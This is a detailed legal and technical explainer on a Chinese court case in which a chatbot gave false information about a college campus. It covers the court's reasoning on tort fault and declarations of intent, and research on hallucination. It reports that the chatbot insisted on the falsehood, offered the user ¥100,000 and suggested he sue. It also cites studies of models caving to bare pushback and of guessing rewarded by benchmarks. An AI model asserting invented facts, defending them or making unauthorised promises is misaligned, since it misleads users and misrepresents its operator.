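# The Hangzhou Internet Court's ruling on a chatbot's false answer and its "promise" of ¥100,000

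## The dispute, the judgment and the law behind it

In December 2025 the Hangzhou Internet Court, a Chinese court for online disputes, dismissed a claim by a man surnamed Liang against the company behind a chatbot. The chatbot had given Liang false information about a college campus and stuck to it when he objected. Such an answer is called a hallucination, a false or invented statement that an AI model presents as fact. The chatbot had also told Liang that he would receive ¥100,000 (about US$14,400) if the information was wrong. He sued for ¥9,999. Neither side appealed the dismissal.

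The Chinese judiciary calls the case the country's first infringement dispute over a hallucination, according to MLex's *China court weighs liability in first generative AI 'hallucination' dispute* (2026). It is a tort case, which means it falls under the branch of private law that covers compensation for wrongs outside contract. The sum was small, but the judges had to decide whether a chatbot's statement can bind the company that runs it, and when that company must pay for a wrong answer. Both questions concern every provider, meaning a company that offers a generative AI service to the public. The provider Liang sued had also developed the model.

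### The conversation of 29 June 2025

The fullest account of the facts comes from *People's Court Daily*, the newspaper of China's Supreme People's Court. 浙江法治报, a legal newspaper in Zhejiang province, carried the text on 28 January 2026 as *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026). Liang accepted the user agreement and registered for the application in March 2025. It was a general-purpose chatbot for writing text and looking things up, and it ran on the company's own large language model, a system that learns from vast amounts of text how to generate more.

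On 29 June Liang asked about applying to a particular college. In late June, candidates who have sat the national entrance examination are choosing where to apply. A report by the state news agency Xinhua, which 浙江法治报 (2026) printed on 2 April, describes the college as a vocational one in Yunnan, in south-west China. *“如果生成内容有误,我将赔偿您10万元”,全国首例因“AI幻觉”引发的侵权案在杭州宣判* (杭州日报, 2026), an article in the city's daily newspaper, describes Liang as the elder brother of an examination candidate, so he was apparently asking on someone else's behalf.

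The chatbot's answer contained false information about one of the college's campuses. Liang found the mistake (according to Xinhua, after checking several other sources). 杭州日报 quotes him as telling the chatbot, "You liar! There is no such campus." The chatbot replied that the campus did exist. It then generated a proposed settlement under which the user would receive ¥100,000 if the content turned out to be wrong, and at some point it also suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The chatbot admitted that its answer had been inaccurate only after Liang pasted in admissions information from the college's official website.

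Chinese chatbots have offered users money in at least one other case. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* mentions a security guard who drew wide attention in 2025 after a chatbot offered him ¥100,000 for his poetry and proposed a date for signing the contract. The deal never went through.

### The claim, the defences and the findings

Liang sued on 25 July 2025, less than four weeks after the conversation. He argued that the false information had misled him and harmed his interests, and that the chatbot had promised compensation. He asked for ¥9,999, not the ¥100,000. A June report by the *Yangcheng Evening News* journalist 黎 (2026), *AI宣称说错就赔10万元，有人当真索赔近万元，法院判决：承诺无效*, describes the ¥9,999 as compensation for the loss that Liang said the wrong answer had caused him.

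Liang therefore made two legal arguments, one based on the promise and the other in tort. A person who makes a binding promise to pay owes the money even if they were not careless. For a promise to be binding, Chinese civil law requires a declaration of intent (意思表示), an expression of will meant to create, change or end legal rights and duties. A tort claim doesn't require a promise, but the claimant must show harm and, as a rule, that the defendant was at fault. Liang would not have had to prove most of this if his argument about the promise had succeeded.

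In its defence, the company argued that the conversation contained no declaration of intent because a model had generated it, that the company was not at fault because it had taken the care the law expected of it, and that Liang had suffered no actual loss.

The court accepted all three. In brief, it found that:

- the promise of ¥100,000 bound no one, because an AI system is not a person in law and the company had not expressed any such intention through it;
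- the chatbot is a service and not a product, so the company would be liable only if it was at fault;
- the company was not at fault, since it had displayed prominent warnings and used techniques common in the industry to make answers more accurate;
- Liang had produced no valid evidence of the loss he alleged;
- the false information had not materially affected the decision about where to apply, so it had caused no such loss.

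According to Xinhua, users saw an on-screen warning that the content was for reference only and that they should check it carefully. The news site 环球网 reported that the company has since changed some parameters of its algorithms to reduce errors. The site also published an interview with Xiao Wan, the head of the court's cross-border trade division.

Lawyers who spoke to Xinhua thought the facts somewhat unusual, because Liang had suffered no obvious harm to his person or property and had used a general-purpose chatbot rather than a more accurate tool built for a particular industry. That seems right, and both facts made the claim much easier to defend against.

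### The court and the rules it applied

China opened the Hangzhou Internet Court in August 2017 as the first court of its kind, and added two more, in Beijing and Guangzhou, the following year. Internet courts hear certain types of cases that arise from online activity, such as disputes over online services and online infringement. The parties usually file their claims, exchange evidence and attend hearings over the internet. The judges apply the same Civil Code as judges elsewhere in China. Internet courts are courts of first instance, so a losing party in Hangzhou can normally appeal to the city's intermediate court.

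The central provision in Liang's case was Article 1165(1) of the Civil Code. It holds people liable if, through fault, they infringe another person's civil rights or interests and so cause damage, as a *Workers' Daily* article explains in 中财网's *“AI幻觉”一本正经地胡编乱造，侵权责任谁担？* (2026). A second rule applies when a statute presumes fault, and it requires the defendant to disprove that fault. The Hangzhou court applied the first rule, which leaves the burden of proof with the claimant. Sixth Tone interprets the ruling to mean that users must prove both the developer's fault and actual harm.

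Lawyers divide Article 1165(1) into four elements, all of which the claimant needs: a wrongful act, fault, loss, and a causal link between the act and the loss. Zhu (2026), in *论人工智能生成错误个人信息的侵权责任*, contrasts this method with that of Article 998 of the Code, under which judges weigh competing interests. Article 998 concerns personality rights such as reputation, and it lets a court weigh the seriousness of the consequences against the purpose of the conduct, for example. Under Article 1165(1), nothing can make up for a missing element, so even a very careless defendant owes no compensation if they caused no loss.

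Liang said that he had missed a chance to apply, had spent money or effort checking the information, and had then borne the cost of pursuing his rights. The court classed all this as pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not follow from injury to a person, to property or to another protected right. When someone breaks a stranger's arm or window, they invade a right that the law protects against everybody, and the injury itself goes a long way towards showing that the conduct was wrongful. Pure economic loss does not show that anyone acted wrongfully, so the judges had to ask whether the company had breached a duty of care by failing to take the precautions that the law expected.

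The second element, fault, means intention or carelessness. Nobody suggested that the company meant to deceive Liang, and the test for carelessness is again whether the defendant took the precautions expected of it. The first two elements therefore raised much the same question in this case, which is why commentary on the judgment focuses so heavily on the duty of care.

For the third element, the claimant must prove that the loss happened. For the fourth, the court applied the adequate causation test, which requires that the act was a condition of the harm and is of a kind that ordinarily makes such harm more likely. Liang failed on fault, loss and causation, so he would have lost the tort claim even if the court had sided with him on any two of them.

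Some torts do not require fault. Under product liability, a producer is liable if its defective product injures someone, however careful the producer was. This is why the parties' dispute was partly about whether a chatbot is a product or a service, because the company's precautions could protect it from liability only if the chatbot was a service.

The Civil Code does not spell out what precautions a chatbot company should take, so the court turned to the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government departments issued in 2023. Two provisions mattered, according to *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (CTILS, 2026), the most detailed analysis in English, by Seagull Song and Wang Mo of the law firm King & Wood Mallesons. The court relied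 on Article 2(1), which sets the scope of the Measures, to class the application as a generative AI service. Article 4(5) requires providers to take effective measures to make generated content more accurate and reliable. The court read this as requiring reasonable effort, not a guarantee that every answer will be right. It held providers to a stricter standard for content that the law forbids, which does not include a mistake about a campus.

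### Dates and sources

The court had ruled by 29 December 2025, when it published a notice about the case on its official WeChat account. The notice's title, which CTILS gives in translation, already describes the judgment as having taken legal effect. Dai, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety*, a practitioners' guide, give the same publication date. Many reports wrongly place the ruling in January 2026. Ivy Liang, a director at the law firm Gowling WLG, for example, writes that the court dismissed the claims that month.

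The notice also helps to date the ruling roughly. In an ordinary Chinese civil case, the parties have fifteen days from receiving a first-instance judgment to appeal, and the judgment takes effect when that period ends. If this one was in force by 29 December, both sides must have received it by about the middle of the month. Song and Wang and Sixth Tone both date the decision to December 2025. Together, these dates suggest that the court ruled in the first half of December, though the commentators may have taken the month from the notice, in which case the judgment could be somewhat older.

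The mistaken date probably comes from the way the news spread. Lawyers picked up the notice first, and the Chinese business site Huxiu had reposted Song and Wang's analysis by 12 January. The general press followed about two weeks later. *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li Jiaohao, 2026) appeared in English on 27 January, and the *People's Court Daily* text was in print in Zhejiang the next day. 杭州日报 wrote at the time that the court had ruled "recently", which a reader abroad could easily take to mean January. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court publicised the case again in June 2026.

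The judgment was not public when CTILS published the analysis in February 2026. The press reports and legal commentaries do not give the company's name, the case number or the exact date of the decision. Everything known about the reasoning comes from summaries, mostly the court's own or ones based on them. There are also fewer independent accounts than the volume of coverage suggests. The passages on the court's reasoning in 浙江法治报 and 杭州日报 are almost word for word the same, so their agreement confirms very little. The lawyers' analysis is a more useful check because it includes points the newspapers left out, including the fact that the company's model had completed the security assessment and filing required by the state.

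These accounts agree closely on the law but differ on the facts, most obviously about the campus. Li Jiaohao writes that the chatbot gave the wrong location for a main campus. Sixth Tone and *Can you sue AI for lying?* (Li Shigong, *Beijing Review*, 2026) report that it invented a campus. The *People's Court Daily* text mentions only inaccurate information about "a certain campus", while Xiao Wan told 环球网 that the error concerned the main one. These versions may well describe the same mistake. If the chatbot placed the main campus somewhere the college has no premises, the location was wrong and the campus it described did not exist. Liang's outburst and the chatbot's reply that the campus was real fit that reading.

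The sources also disagree about whose college application was at stake. 杭州日报 and Li Jiaohao both say Liang was making enquiries for a sibling, but Xiao said Liang himself was applying to the college. This has some legal relevance because one of the losses Liang alleged was a missed chance to apply, which would not have been his loss if the candidate was his sibling. The summaries do not mention the point, and the court did not need to consider it once it had found no evidence of any loss. In a smaller discrepancy, Xinhua reports that Liang came across the chatbot app in June, three months after the date *People's Court Daily* gives for his registration.

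The order of events in the conversation is also uncertain. In the *People's Court Daily* text, the chatbot first offers the ¥100,000, then receives the official admissions material and admits its error, and only then suggests a lawsuit. Most other accounts put the suggestion together with the offer, and 杭州日报 quotes the two as a single sentence. If that quotation comes from the chat record, it is the better evidence, though the chatbot may have made the suggestion twice. Only Sixth Tone places both the offer and the suggestion after Liang presented his proof. In every version, Liang had already told the chatbot that its answer was false before it offered him money, so the offer may have led him to expect a payment but can hardly have persuaded him that the campus was real.

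## Hallucination: why a chatbot gives false answers and defends them

The chatbot's error, its insistence that it was right, and its offer of money need separate explanations. Researchers can explain the error quite well and have reproduced this kind of insistence in experiments. They can only guess why the chatbot offered money and suggested a lawsuit, because neither the model nor its logs are public.

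### How a model comes to invent a campus

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text and learns to predict which word, or piece of a word, comes next. Developers score the model only on how much probability it gives to the text that people actually wrote, not on whether that text is true. The resulting base model can continue any text by repeatedly adding a likely next word, again without any check on whether the sentences are true.

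For spelling, grammar and famous facts that hardly matters, since the likely continuation is nearly always the right one. The campuses of a small vocational college in Yunnan are harder. They may appear only on the college's website and in a few admissions brochures, and nobody could work out their locations from the college's name. But many Chinese colleges have several campuses, and thousands of pages describe them in much the same way. A fluent description of a campus is therefore a likely continuation of Liang's question, whether or not the campus exists.

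Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, put this argument into mathematical form. (Three of the four work at OpenAI.) They compare writing an answer with the easier task of judging whether a given answer is valid. Any model can serve as such a judge: an answer counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. Suppose someone tests this judge on a mixture of half true statements and half random false ones. The share of false statements that the model produces when it writes then obeys

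error rate ≥ 2 × the judge's error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid answers, |E| the number of possible wrong ones, and δ a measure of how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in its training text. The last two terms are usually small. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for one right one, and pretraining itself pushes δ towards zero. If the judge errs on 10% of statements, the model will write falsehoods at least about 20% of the time.

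The judge's error rate depends on how many facts the model has no way to learn. Kalai and colleagues estimate this using an idea from Alan Turing. If 20 of every 100 birds in a naturalist's notebook belong to species that appear there only once, the chance that the next bird will be of a new species is roughly 20%. Similarly, the share of facts that occur only once in the training text gives an estimate of how much the text leaves out. If 20% of birthday facts occur exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence it trained on was true.

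Suppose a model is trained on 100 million statements about birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of their fact. The theorem starts from that 20% and subtracts two corrections. The first, for the number of wrong dates, is 2/364, or about half a percentage point. The second, for the sample size, is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of statements, or about 1.5 points here. A perfectly calibrated base model (δ = 0) would therefore get at least 18% wrong. With only a million statements, the second correction would be about 12 points, making the guarantee much weaker. The theorem also assumes that the facts are entirely random and independent of each other. Campus locations don't fully meet that assumption, though those of little-known colleges come close.

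### Why guessing survives further training

A model could avoid all these errors by answering "I don't know". Developers can teach it to do this in the second stage, post-training, when they turn the base model into an assistant. But Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests encourage guessing instead. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance. On such a test, a model with a 10% chance of being right gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining, so always guessing maximizes its expected score.

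"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model a confidence threshold t and scoring each correct answer as one point, each abstention as zero, and each wrong answer as a loss of t/(1 − t) points. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is 60% likely to be right would then expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points from answering, so it should abstain. In general, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds t.

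An accuracy score doesn't separate wrong answers from questions a model declined to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini higher, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

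Human raters may also encourage models to guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that the people who rate answers during post-training often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one, and that models learn this preference. The arithmetic behind the incentive to guess is hard to dispute. It is much less certain how much the incentive contributes to hallucinations in any particular product, because two models such as OpenAI's differ in more than how their developers rewarded guesses.

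### Why it stuck to the answer

Each time a user sends a message, the model receives the whole conversation again, including its own earlier answers, and continues it. If the conversation already states that the campus exists, the model is more likely to write text that agrees. According to *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025), repeated wrong answers in a conversation make the model more likely to produce the same falsehood again.

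Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, isolated the effect of showing a model its own first answer. They asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a given city, then passed on advice from a fictitious second model and asked again. In some runs the model's first answer stayed visible, and in others they replaced it with "xx". Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the first answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. When the advice was blank and the first answer was visible, the model never changed its answer.

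Models also make new false claims to support earlier ones. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) examined wrong answers that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had backed up with false explanations. In separate tests, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. Those models are now old, but the result is relevant to Liang's conversation because it shows that a chatbot can defend a claim it would reject if asked about it separately.

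What Liang wrote also seems to have mattered, since simply contradicting the chatbot failed but giving it the official admissions information worked. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) reports the same pattern in small open models. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 119 of 200 trivia questions correctly at first. It corrected 12 of its 81 errors when told only "I think that's wrong" and 65 when the objection contained the right answer. The bare objection also made it abandon 71 of its 119 right answers, so a user learns little from whether a chatbot backs down. Starting a new chat corrected none of the 81 errors.

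Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, got a more hopeful result using multiple-choice questions and the challenge "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?". The model Qwen3-4B corrected 12% of its wrong answers when its replies were limited to 96 tokens (words or pieces of words), and 43% when the limit was 1,024. It also gave up 8.4% of its right answers under the shorter limit and 13.6% under the longer one. The gap between Lee's figures and Tran's may come partly from the format. Lee's model only had to pick the right answer from the options given, whereas Tran's models, like Liang's chatbot, had to recall it. Both researchers used models far smaller than a leading commercial chatbot, and neither result shows that chatbots generally insist on their answers. Insisting and caving in are both well documented, so nobody could have confidently predicted which Liang would get.

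### The money and the court

No comparable body of experiments explains the offer of ¥100,000. The simplest conjecture extends the explanation above. By the time the chatbot made the offer, the conversation had become a quarrel. People who are sure they are right often back a denial with a bet or a promise, and a quarrel about an online service in China might well end with someone naming an internet court. A model that continues the quarrel in a likely way could produce both the offer and the mention of a court without any instruction about compensation. The chatbot that offered a security guard money for his poetry named the same sum, which may only mean that ¥100,000 is a common round figure in text of this kind.

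The offer may instead have come from hidden instructions the company gave the model on handling complaints, or from training on customer-service dialogues in which staff promised refunds. Researchers could test these explanations by running the same conversation many times on the same version of the model, with and without the instructions, and counting the offers. They would need the company's cooperation, and the company has since changed some of the algorithm's parameters. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, describes hallucinations in general as falsehoods that arise without belief or any intention to deceive, and nothing known about the offer suggests that it was different.

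### What retrieval does, and how it fails

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the best known of the accuracy measures common in the industry. The application turns the user's question into a search, ranks the passages it finds, and gives the model the top few along with the question. The model then bases its answer on those passages. In Liang's case, a successful search would have fetched the admissions page that he eventually pasted in himself. Whether using RAG is legally enough depends on the duty of care.

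Retrieval helps greatly when it supplies the right material. Tran gave four models one retrieved sentence for each question they had answered wrong twice. The models corrected between 67% and 76% of their errors when the sentence contained the answer, and at most 12% when it did not. *VELD-QA* (2026) reports a similar contrast for much stronger systems answering questions about long documents. Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 1.9 to 4.2 points below their best when the search returned all the relevant pages, and 35 to 39 points below it when the search missed one.

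The most obvious retrieval failure is fetching the wrong document. A page may be about the right college and still not list its campuses. According to *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026), a model may then fill in the missing fact from what it learned in training, and the result reads as smoothly as a supported answer. Links to sources offer little protection. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tested commercial retrieval products and found that 98% of CustomGPT.ai's wrong answers cited sources and that all of Gemini's came with retrieved passages.

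When an application finds no useful documents, it must either decline or answer anyway. *Sufficient Context* (2024) found that models often made something up when the documents did not contain enough to answer the question. Developers can suppress this with a strict instruction, but the model may then decline questions it could have answered correctly. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) told a model to answer only from the supplied text and gave it passages that were true but irrelevant. The model declined in all 147 runs, including on questions it could answer from memory. With no passages and a different instruction, it had got 83.7% right. Even with ordinary retrieved passages, it scored about six points lower than with none, because it declined whenever the passages did not state the answer.

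A model may also have the right document and not use it. *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (2026) broke medical questions down into separate points of reasoning. In 28.4% of cases, models overrode the retrieved evidence with what they had learned in training. The evidence itself was at fault in 7.0%, and retrieval helped in 38.1%. Models can misread a document too. In *VELD-QA*, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 25.9 points even when it had every relevant page. In 87% of such errors by the Gemini models, the model cited the correct page but took the wrong value from it.

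The closest parallel to an invented campus comes from *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026), which asked models to recommend "skills", add-on packages for AI agents. Between 6.5% and 62% of the names they gave belonged to no real package. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented 49.4% of its names even though it could search the web and had instructions to verify each one. A search can show that a phrase appears on the web without showing that it names a real package, and a college's name next to a town's name could mislead a chatbot in the same way. The public accounts do not establish whether the chatbot searched for anything before it answered Liang, so these findings do not show what happened in his case.

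### How often models are wrong

The court treated hallucinations as something providers cannot yet eliminate. The most relevant measurements for the period of the dispute are in *警惕AI“信口开河”* (Jiang Zhenhui, Lu Yi and colleagues, 2025), a University of Hong Kong test of 37 American and Chinese models. The questions were in Chinese, according to the university's announcement of 9 September 2025. Some required precise facts, and others contained a false premise, such as a complaint about an iPhone bought in 2000. When asked which weekday the 2020 Spring Festival fell on, one model gave the wrong date and weekday and added that a formula had confirmed them.

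Scores on factual questions ranged from 19 to 73 out of 100. The best Chinese model, ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro in reasoning mode, scored 60. Scores for following instructions and staying faithful to a supplied text were much higher, up to 100. Liang's chatbot has not been named, so its place in this ranking is unknown, but a false statement about a college was a common kind of error for models that year.

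Models have improved a good deal since. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, wrote 6,000 difficult questions on 42 subjects for the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Models answer without search or other tools and have instructions to abstain unless they are confident. The "hallucination rate" in this test is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not get right. It is easy to misread: a rate of 81% does not mean that 81% of answers are false. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version of October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, so newer models face a harder set. The published scores imply the following approximate shares of all questions:

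| Model | Source | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | Jackson and colleagues | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Jackson and colleagues | 36% | 31% | 33% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Artificial Analysis | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Artificial Analysis | 59% | 5% | 37% |

Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it also gives more than four times as many wrong answers because it declines to answer far less often. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, so it answers at most 4% of all questions wrongly. The questions are deliberately hard, so these figures are a poor guide to the error rate in everyday use.

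Narrower tests gave mixed results. Monperrus (2026) asked 29 models about his own biography and found that several, including the GPT-5 family and Claude Sonnet 4.5, made no false statements, though one person's life is a very small sample. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on 270 programming questions about impossible or nonexistent things. Every model hallucinated on eleven of the questions, and none did on ten. Two thirds of the hallucinations showed no sign of doubt.

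Researchers disagree about whether hallucinations can be eliminated, even in principle. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* argues that some hallucination is unavoidable, and Shao expects hallucinations to last as long as models work by predicting the next word. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A program with a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator, and "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate, but it would be of little use to someone like Liang, who wanted a chatbot that could discuss any college in China.

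The court's premise was therefore right for general-purpose chatbots in 2025, and it still holds at the end of 2026. But it does not settle how far a provider could have lowered the hallucination rate, and the evidence on that is less favourable to the industry. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model in the 2025 test, answered only 16% of the questions correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26%, against 81% for GPT-5. Developers could already build a model that declined most of the questions it could not answer, if they accepted that it would answer fewer questions overall.

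## Declaration of intent: why the promise of ¥100,000 bound no one

If an employee had typed the offer of ¥100,000 to Liang on the company's behalf, the company might well have owed him the money. The court therefore had to explain why it mattered that a model had generated the words.

Under Article 133 of the Civil Code, people create, change and end legal relationships through declarations of intent, such as an offer to sell a flat, a will or a notice ending a lease. Lawyers look for both an intention to bring about a legal result and an outward expression of that intention. "I might lend you my car one day" is not a declaration of intent because it shows no such intention, and neither is a decision that someone keeps to themselves. For offers, Article 472 also requires definite content and a sign that the person making the offer agrees to be bound if the other side accepts.

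The chatbot made a definite statement in the first person that named a sum and a condition, but it was unclear whose will the statement expressed. The court considered separately whether the AI system had made the promise on its own behalf and whether the company had made it through the system.

Speakers can be legally bound by a declaration they did not intend to make. Chinese lawyers took the concept of a declaration of intent largely from German law, where the textbook example is a visitor to a wine auction in Trier who waves to a friend and finds that the auctioneer has counted the wave as a bid. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in 1984, when a savings bank had written a letter as though it had already given a guarantee. The court held that people make a valid declaration if, with proper care, they could have realised how others would understand their conduct,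 although they may be able to rescind it for mistake. On that approach, a company cannot win merely by showing that none of its staff wanted to pay, because a court must also consider how a sensible user would have understood the words.

### The court's four reasons

The account in 浙江法治报 gives four reasons for the court's conclusion, which work as premises:

1. An AI system is not a civil subject (someone who can hold rights and duties), so it cannot make a declaration of its own or act as messenger, agent or representative for somebody else's.
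2. The company did not use the model as a tool to set or convey an intention to pay.
3. General social views and trade practice did not yet make it reasonable for Liang to rely on a randomly generated "promise".
4. No evidence showed that the company had ever outwardly agreed to stand by what the model generated.

Only the point about legal status concerns the AI system itself. As CTILS explains, Chinese law recognises three kinds of civil subject: natural persons, legal persons such as companies, and unincorporated organisations. A company has no mind, but it can own property and owe money because legislation makes it a civil subject. No Chinese legislation does the same for an AI system. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, approves of this part of the judgment in a comment printed beside the newspaper's account.

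The chatbot owed Liang nothing because it is not a legal person, but this does much less to show that the company owed nothing. If AI systems were legal persons, the chatbot might owe the ¥100,000. The company would still owe nothing unless it had authorised the chatbot to make such promises or made it appear authorised. The company could therefore have won without a ruling on the legal status of AI, as long as the court's other findings stood.

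The remark about messengers is hard to defend. An agent decides what to say, within limits, whereas a messenger only carries somebody else's statement. A letter can do that, and so can a six-year-old who is too young to make a contract, so it is not obvious why a computer program would need legal status to do it. This made little difference in Liang's case, because the court went on to ask whether the company had used the model as a tool, which is essentially the same question.

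The finding about tools was essential. If the company had written into the model's hidden instructions that users would receive ¥100,000 for any mistake, the chatbot would have been passing on the company's decision, and the company would have had to pay regardless of AI's legal status. Song and Wang report that there was no evidence of this. But users cannot see a model's hidden instructions, so it is a lot to ask them to prove what those instructions contain. Neither account mentions whether the company had to disclose them.

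It is also unclear how specific the company's intention must be. Song and Wang write of a specific intention to take on liability for compensation. If somebody at the company must have had this particular promise in mind, no company is ever bound by a sentence its model generated. A looser reading would require only that the company had put the model to work on statements of that kind, such as quoting refund terms. Liang loses either way, because the company offered a tool for writing and looking things up and had not set it up to settle complaints. In a case against a shop with a customer-service chatbot, the choice of reading could decide the outcome.

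A company can also agree in advance to be bound by whatever its system generates. If the provider had advertised that it would stand by every answer, Liang would have had a strong case and much more reason to trust the offer. Cheng writes that the court also considered express statements in the user agreement. The summaries do not quote them, but they presumably weighed against finding any such commitment.

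### When reliance is reasonable

The law protects reasonable reliance on a statement. To find it, a court has to decide first whether the claimant actually trusted the statement, and then whether a sensible person in the same position would have.

Liang's case was weak on both questions. He had already called the chatbot a liar when it offered him money, and someone who thinks a chatbot has just invented a campus has little reason to believe what it says about compensation. It is also unclear whether he did anything because of the offer, other than perhaps suing. A sensible person would have had reason to doubt the offer too, because few businesses pay ¥100,000 for a wrong answer about a campus. Song and Wang add that the court thought reliance was unreasonable because generated text is uncertain and probabilistic.

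The promise wasn't binding because nobody at the company had set a prize for catching the chatbot in a mistake, and a sensible user could have guessed as much. The randomness of the chatbot's output can't alone be the reason. A lottery draw is random too, but the operator still has to pay the winners because it set the prizes beforehand.

According to the Chinese summary, the court found that social views and trade practice are "not yet" enough (尚不足以) to support reliance, so the finding is provisional. As more people use AI systems to book, buy and claim refunds, they will have better reasons to take a chatbot's commitments seriously. A later court could then decide this point differently and rule for the user, while accepting the rest of the reasoning.

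The outcome would have been less certain if Liang's reliance had been reasonable. Under the rule on apparent authority in Article 172 of the Civil Code, when someone acts for another without authority, the act is still effective if the other party had reason to believe that the authority existed. The rule concerns agents, and the court had held that an AI system cannot be one. But judges could apply the same idea by analogy, or follow the reasoning of the German savings-bank case and hold the company to words it had carelessly allowed to look like its own. The Hangzhou judges' discussion of reliance suggests that they did not think an AI system's lack of legal status was enough to decide the issue.

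### Scripts, buying agents and Article 48

Some chatbots can only give replies that staff wrote in advance. Such a reply conveys the company's intention just as a printed leaflet would, so the company could not rely on the Hangzhou reasoning. If the software picks the wrong script, the company has made a mistake in expressing itself, and Article 147 of the Code allows a party to ask a court to revoke an act based on a serious misunderstanding. The company would then be asking for release from a commitment, which is a much weaker position than never having made one.

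Under Article 48 of the E-Commerce Law, in force since 2019, a party that uses an automated information system to conclude or perform a contract is bound by what it does through that system. An online shop therefore cannot disown an order that its website accepted automatically, even if no employee decided to accept it.

Liang could have argued that the user agreement was a contract, which the company performed by having the chatbot answer questions, so Article 48 would make those answers the company's own performance. But the company did not agree to everything in an answer by supplying it. An offer of ¥100,000 would be a new obligation, and the company had not used the chatbot to make new agreements with its users. Neither the *People's Court Daily* text nor Song and Wang's analysis mentions Article 48, so it is unclear whether anybody raised it.

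The judgment is consistent with Article 48 if intent requires only that a company has given a system the job of making a certain kind of commitment. If somebody must have intended each commitment individually, the two conflict, because automated contracting would be impossible.

An AI agent that places orders, by contrast, can bind its user. Suppose a user gives one access to a shopping account and tells it to buy a phone for up to ¥5,000, and it orders one for ¥4,800. In the court's terms the software cannot be the user's agent, but the user has used it as a tool for buying things, and the seller has good reason to trust an order from a working account. The user must therefore pay. If the software orders ten phones instead, the seller cannot see that the order exceeds the user's instruction, so it probably binds the user at first. The user could then ask a court to revoke the order under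 Article 147, though a program's error may not count as its user's misunderstanding.

### Shops' chatbots in China

Chinese courts do not appear to have published a judgment on whether a shop must honour what its own chatbot tells customers. The Supreme People's Court's Opinions do not seem to settle the question. The court's announcement of the Opinions (2026) outlines rules on torts and intellectual property but mentions no separate part on declarations of intent. In it, the court explains that it left out questions on which there was not yet enough agreement.

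In *电商智能客服的承诺算不算数？* (2026), Li Peiran, a judge's assistant at the Beijing No. 1 Intermediate People's Court, explains to *Beijing Daily* when a chatbot's answer can bind a shop. A shop's official service bot can add terms to the contract of sale, but a general-purpose model made by another company cannot bind the shop. The answer must also be definite. "Full refund if the goods are damaged in transit" can bind the shop, but an assurance that it will "try to coordinate" cannot. Li says a court would read the answer together with the product page, the order terms, later messages and trade practice. It would not put the whole loss on the shop if the customer knew or should have known that the answer was an obvious error.

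This is guidance, not a ruling, but it explains the Hangzhou judgment well. A shop that installs a bot to describe its refund terms is using the bot to convey those terms, even if no employee wrote the exact sentence. Customers are also entitled to expect a shop to know its own terms.

*AI客服承诺不实怎么办* (*People's Daily*, 2026) reports a dispute of this kind from the spring of 2026, in which a man surnamed Gong was buying a used car through an app. He says the app's official service bot, Xiaogua, told him that the price of ¥28,700 included the transfer and registration fees. After he paid a ¥2,000 deposit, a salesperson asked for another ¥1,000 for the transfer. Gong wanted his deposit back, but on Li's approach he would have a good case for more than that, because the bot's answer was definite, came from the seller's side before he paid, and did not look like an error.

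The China Consumers Association distinguishes between bots much as Li does. An official told *People's Daily* that what a merchant's own bot says is part of the merchant's service, while a third party's general-purpose AI usually cannot make official commitments for anyone else. The association complained that merchants were refusing to honour their bots' answers by claiming that AI does not represent the company's position or that generated text has no legal force. A national standard on combining human and automated customer service took effect on 1 September 2026, and 21世纪经济报道, in *国家标准明日正式实施* (2026), relayed a state television report that merchants could no longer simply use these excuses. The standard itself probably contains no such rule, because the excuses in the broadcast match the association's wording from earlier in August, and *Beijing Daily* says the standard covers how bots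 and staff share work and hand over customers.

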